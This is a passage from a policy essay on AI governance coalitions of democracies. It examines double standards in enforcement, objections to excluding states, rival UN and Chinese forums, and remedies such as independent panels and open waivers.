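### From public opinion to government policy

Governments do not always act on what their citizens believe. No more than a third of respondents in any of the nine countries thought that Russia generally respected international rules. Yet according to press reports that Eisentraut cites, Indian purchases of Russian oil products funded a significant part of the war in Ukraine, and Brazil's purchases surged. Polls and experiments with ordinary people are therefore a weak guide to whether a government would join, obey or resist an AI coalition.

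Government statements on double standards vary. Mauritius complained in 2024 that nobody applied the principle of territorial integrity to the Chagos Islands, which it claims and Britain then held. But it had still voted for UN resolutions against Russia's invasion of Ukraine, citing the same principle. It wanted other states to apply the principle consistently.

Other governments have taken Western inconsistency as permission to follow their own interests. Eisentraut calls them "transactional" because they choose partners for immediate benefits rather than shared values. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told the Munich conference in 2024 that others should admire India for having several options. Kenya's president, William Ruto, said a few months later that his country was facing "forward", where the opportunities were, rather than West or East. Eisentraut contrasts this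 attitude with the non-aligned movement of the Cold War, whose members shared aims such as ending colonial rule and reducing economic inequality.

China and Russia use the same charge of double standards to weaken the rules themselves. When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he listed past Western breaches of international law, including the invasion of Iraq. Observers therefore cannot tell from the accusation what the accuser will do next. For example, the juntas of Mali and its neighbours cited selective sanctions when they left La Francophonie, but they had several other reasons to leave.

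It also matters how well established the rule is. After Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran pointed out that the embassy had helped the former Shah's brutal secret police. Franck observes that neither the UN Security Council nor the International Court of Justice was willing to consider this as an excuse. Almost every government relied on diplomatic immunity, which was centuries old, and none wanted to lose it because of American misconduct. A democratic test for AI would lack this protection because it would be new, a few states would have written it, and many governments would gain from its collapse.

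### Objections to exclusion itself

Even perfectly consistent enforcement would not satisfy everyone, because some critics object to a closed coalition however fairly it selects its members. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply to Amodei's essay, Ryan (2026) welcomed the essay's proposals for testing AI models but thought a coalition of democracies would lack both verification and legitimacy.

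Verification requires access to the places where dangerous systems are built, and some of these will be outside the coalition. A pathogen designed with AI would endanger people whether or not their government was a member. Poorer countries may be especially exposed because their health systems and computer networks are weaker, but Ryan notes that Amodei's plan treats them only as recipients of benefits. He thinks rules are legitimate only if those who must follow them have some part in writing them, and that democracies would undermine their own claim to authority if they wrote the rules without giving others a say.

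Ryan prefers the example of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and its inspectors, who work in rival as well as friendly countries. He acknowledges that inspections are much harder in biology and computing. In 2001, after about a decade of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft agreement on verifying the ban on biological weapons. He takes this as a reason to start designing inspections early.

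The nuclear treaty only partly supports his view of legitimacy. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members, yet nearly every country has joined. Open inequality can evidently win wide acceptance if states agree to it and gain something in return. But India has never joined, largely because it considers the treaty discriminatory, and it later built nuclear weapons. An AI regime that alienated even one or two capable states could have a similar gap.

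How far Ryan's objection applies depends on what the coalition does. States are generally free to treat one another differently unless a specific rule forbids it (Verfassungsblog, 2025). A group that only shared chips among its members would not be governing outsiders, so it would need little consent from them. Amodei's coalition would need more outside support, because it might deny outsiders essential technology and would need their cooperation to control AI-assisted attacks.

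*Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), a commentary from China's Fudan University by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, argued that Amodei's plan ties technical standards to ideology and serves both American strategy and Anthropic's commercial needs. Compulsory testing, for example, would cost Anthropic little, because it already runs such tests, but could burden smaller companies and developers of open models.

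The commentary identifies an inconsistency in the plan, though it does not accuse anyone of enforcing a democratic rule selectively. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use, but Yao and Guo argue that a rule meant to protect humanity would apply everywhere. Amodei's concern that rulers could turn such weapons on their own citizens explains the limit, but people in other countries have good reason to want protection too. Yao and Guo work at a university in the country that the plan would shut out, but this does not weaken their argument.

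### Alternatives to a Western coalition

States that dislike a Western coalition have other forums. In July 2026 the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, open to all 193 member states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

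That ranking suggests many governments want the means to develop AI even more than they want rules. The UN can give them a voice but has no chips to distribute. A scientific panel that reported to the meeting found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

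Tanner and colleagues also summarise a discussion among AI policy specialists later that month. Several saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to influence AI governance. Others found it abstract and could not see what it would lead to. The United States sent only a working-level delegation.

China is building a rival institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. No Western states and few African ones signed. Chinese officials present it as a partnership that helps countries develop their own AI, rather than an exclusive club. Some specialists considered it more symbolic than a real commitment, and thought China had helped other countries more by releasing AI models that anyone can download.

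China proposed this organisation before either Pax Silica or Amodei's essay existed, so the timing does not suggest that Western double standards over democracy created it. China also has its own reasons for wanting to lead. A restrictive coalition could still help China recruit members. States without access to American chips would have little to lose by joining, and a record of exceptions for the Gulf monarchies would make it easier for Chinese diplomats to call the democratic test a pretext.

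So far, many non-aligned governments have avoided choosing between these groups. The leaders of Rwanda, Nigeria, Namibia and Togo joined a new UN-linked commission on AI, along with executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. So did the leader of Kazakhstan, which had joined Pax Silica the month before. France brought Brazil, India, Kenya and Egypt into the discussions at the G7 summit. African governments share no single position in this record. None of the governments named here had to give up one forum to enter another.

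Even members of the American group have a more immediate concern than democratic consistency, which is access to American technology. After Washington blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June, many Pax Silica signatories sought reassurance that they could keep using advanced American models, Tanner and colleagues report. Some companies are turning to Chinese models because they find American ones too expensive or hard to obtain. A coalition that applied its democratic test consistently could still lose partners if they could not rely on it for the technology it had promised.

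### Reasons the damage may be limited

Defenders of a selective coalition can reply that states will join to get chips, whatever they think of its principles. In January 2026, when India was expected to sign the Pax Silica declaration, the Indian magazine The Week published *How Pax Silica would help India take advantage of Gulf AI infrastructure*. The article listed the benefits to India as Gulf investment, steadier supplies of minerals, a larger role in semiconductor production and jobs for Indian engineers. It also presented the presence of the UAE and Qatar as an advantage. India signed the following month.

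This reply is convincing about membership but less so about legitimacy, since a state that joins the coalition for the reward of chips may not see its rules as legitimate. It may follow them only while inspectors are watching or until a competitor makes a better offer. The coalition would then have to spend more on monitoring and would have trouble persuading members to act against their interests, such as by refusing a profitable sale to an offender.

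Defenders also point out that many accusers are opportunists. Eisentraut notes that Arab governments condemn Israel's treatment of Palestinians but say little about China's treatment of Uyghur Muslims. In December 2023 Egypt's foreign minister, Sameh Shoukry, said that the Global South was losing confidence in the values the North had promoted, though his own government had benefited for a decade from Western reluctance to apply them to Egypt.

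Exposing an accuser's motives may satisfy officials without persuading anyone else, so an enforcer does better to ask whether the charge of double standards is true. The American experiment found that a charge from Russia was about as damaging as one from Germany. In a follow-up with 3,200 Americans in January 2022, participants also read a US government response. Approval did not recover when the response dismissed the charge as a distraction.

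The last reply is that partial enforcement may be better than none. Eisentraut argues that Western governments should admit their inconsistencies but maintain that an order with double standards is better than one without standards. Her example is European governments that hesitated to break with the Sahel's juntas because they feared that Russian mercenaries would take Europe's place. She concludes that full consistency is neither possible nor always desirable.

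Dworkin, by contrast, prefers a uniform rule, even a bad one. Which view is better depends on what the rule is meant to achieve. If a coalition refuses to sell surveillance systems to one repressive police force, it protects people in that country even if a police force elsewhere obtains them, so partial enforcement is worthwhile. But if the aim is to deter coups everywhere, each exception weakens the deterrent, as critics of the decision on Egypt warned.

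### Possible remedies

Consistent enforcement would answer the charge of favouritism, but it would not by itself satisfy states that object to exclusion. They want a share in making the rules or a realistic way to join.

Published criteria would have to be precise to expose favouritism, but a precise test can still be a poor one. *The Emerging Right to Democratic Governance* (Franck, 1992) listed the states whose laws provided for multiparty elections by secret ballot. The list included Egypt, Zimbabwe and the Soviet Union, and Franck noted that the fairness of such elections was a separate question. A coalition could apply this test evenly and still admit governments that rigged their elections. A better test would have to cover the courts, the press and the treatment of opponents, which someone would have to assess using their own judgement.

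It therefore matters who does the judging. An independent panel could decide whether a state met the criteria or had breached them, and leave governments to choose the response. Officials could still spare a useful partner, but they could not pretend, as the United States did over Egypt, that nothing had happened. The UN's scientific panel on AI works similarly. Its 40 members come from every UN region, and its leaders declined to recommend policies so that governments would trust its findings. Including experts from non-member states would also partly answer Ryan's objection.

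Ryan would give outsiders more power than this. He wants a UN process on verification in which the most exposed countries have a central role in setting standards. He also wants a body with broader membership than any coalition, which could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. This would do the most for legitimacy, but the United States and China would both have to accept limits on their own companies. A panel that could only publish findings is a more realistic start.

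When a coalition decides that it needs an offending state, an open waiver would help. The coalition would name the breach, explain the exception and set a date for reviewing it. The follow-up experiment partly supports this approach. In the story about refugees, the whataboutist charge lowered approval by 11 points less when the US government admitted problems and said it had taken steps to fix them. In the story about election interference, however, no response helped. Admitting an exception may therefore do little good unless the enforcer also corrects it. If every waiver went to a rich or well-armed state, publishing the list would make the pattern easier to see.

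Unelected governments could meet conditions on conduct, such as allowing inspections and keeping shared technology away from police units that persecute critics, so these conditions would require fewer exceptions. The conditions should also bind the founders, or critics could repeat, with better evidence, the objection Yao and Guo made about autonomous weapons. As with Amodei's standards, though, a government could comply and still be very repressive.

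A coalition could also do without a democratic test, as Pax Silica does. It would give up a reward that might encourage some governments to hold freer elections, and excluded states would still object to being denied chips. But having no test would be more honest than adopting one that members did not intend to apply. Before announcing a test, members would need to decide whether they would turn away a state like the UAE, with its capital and energy, for failing it. If they would not, conditions on conduct are the better choice.
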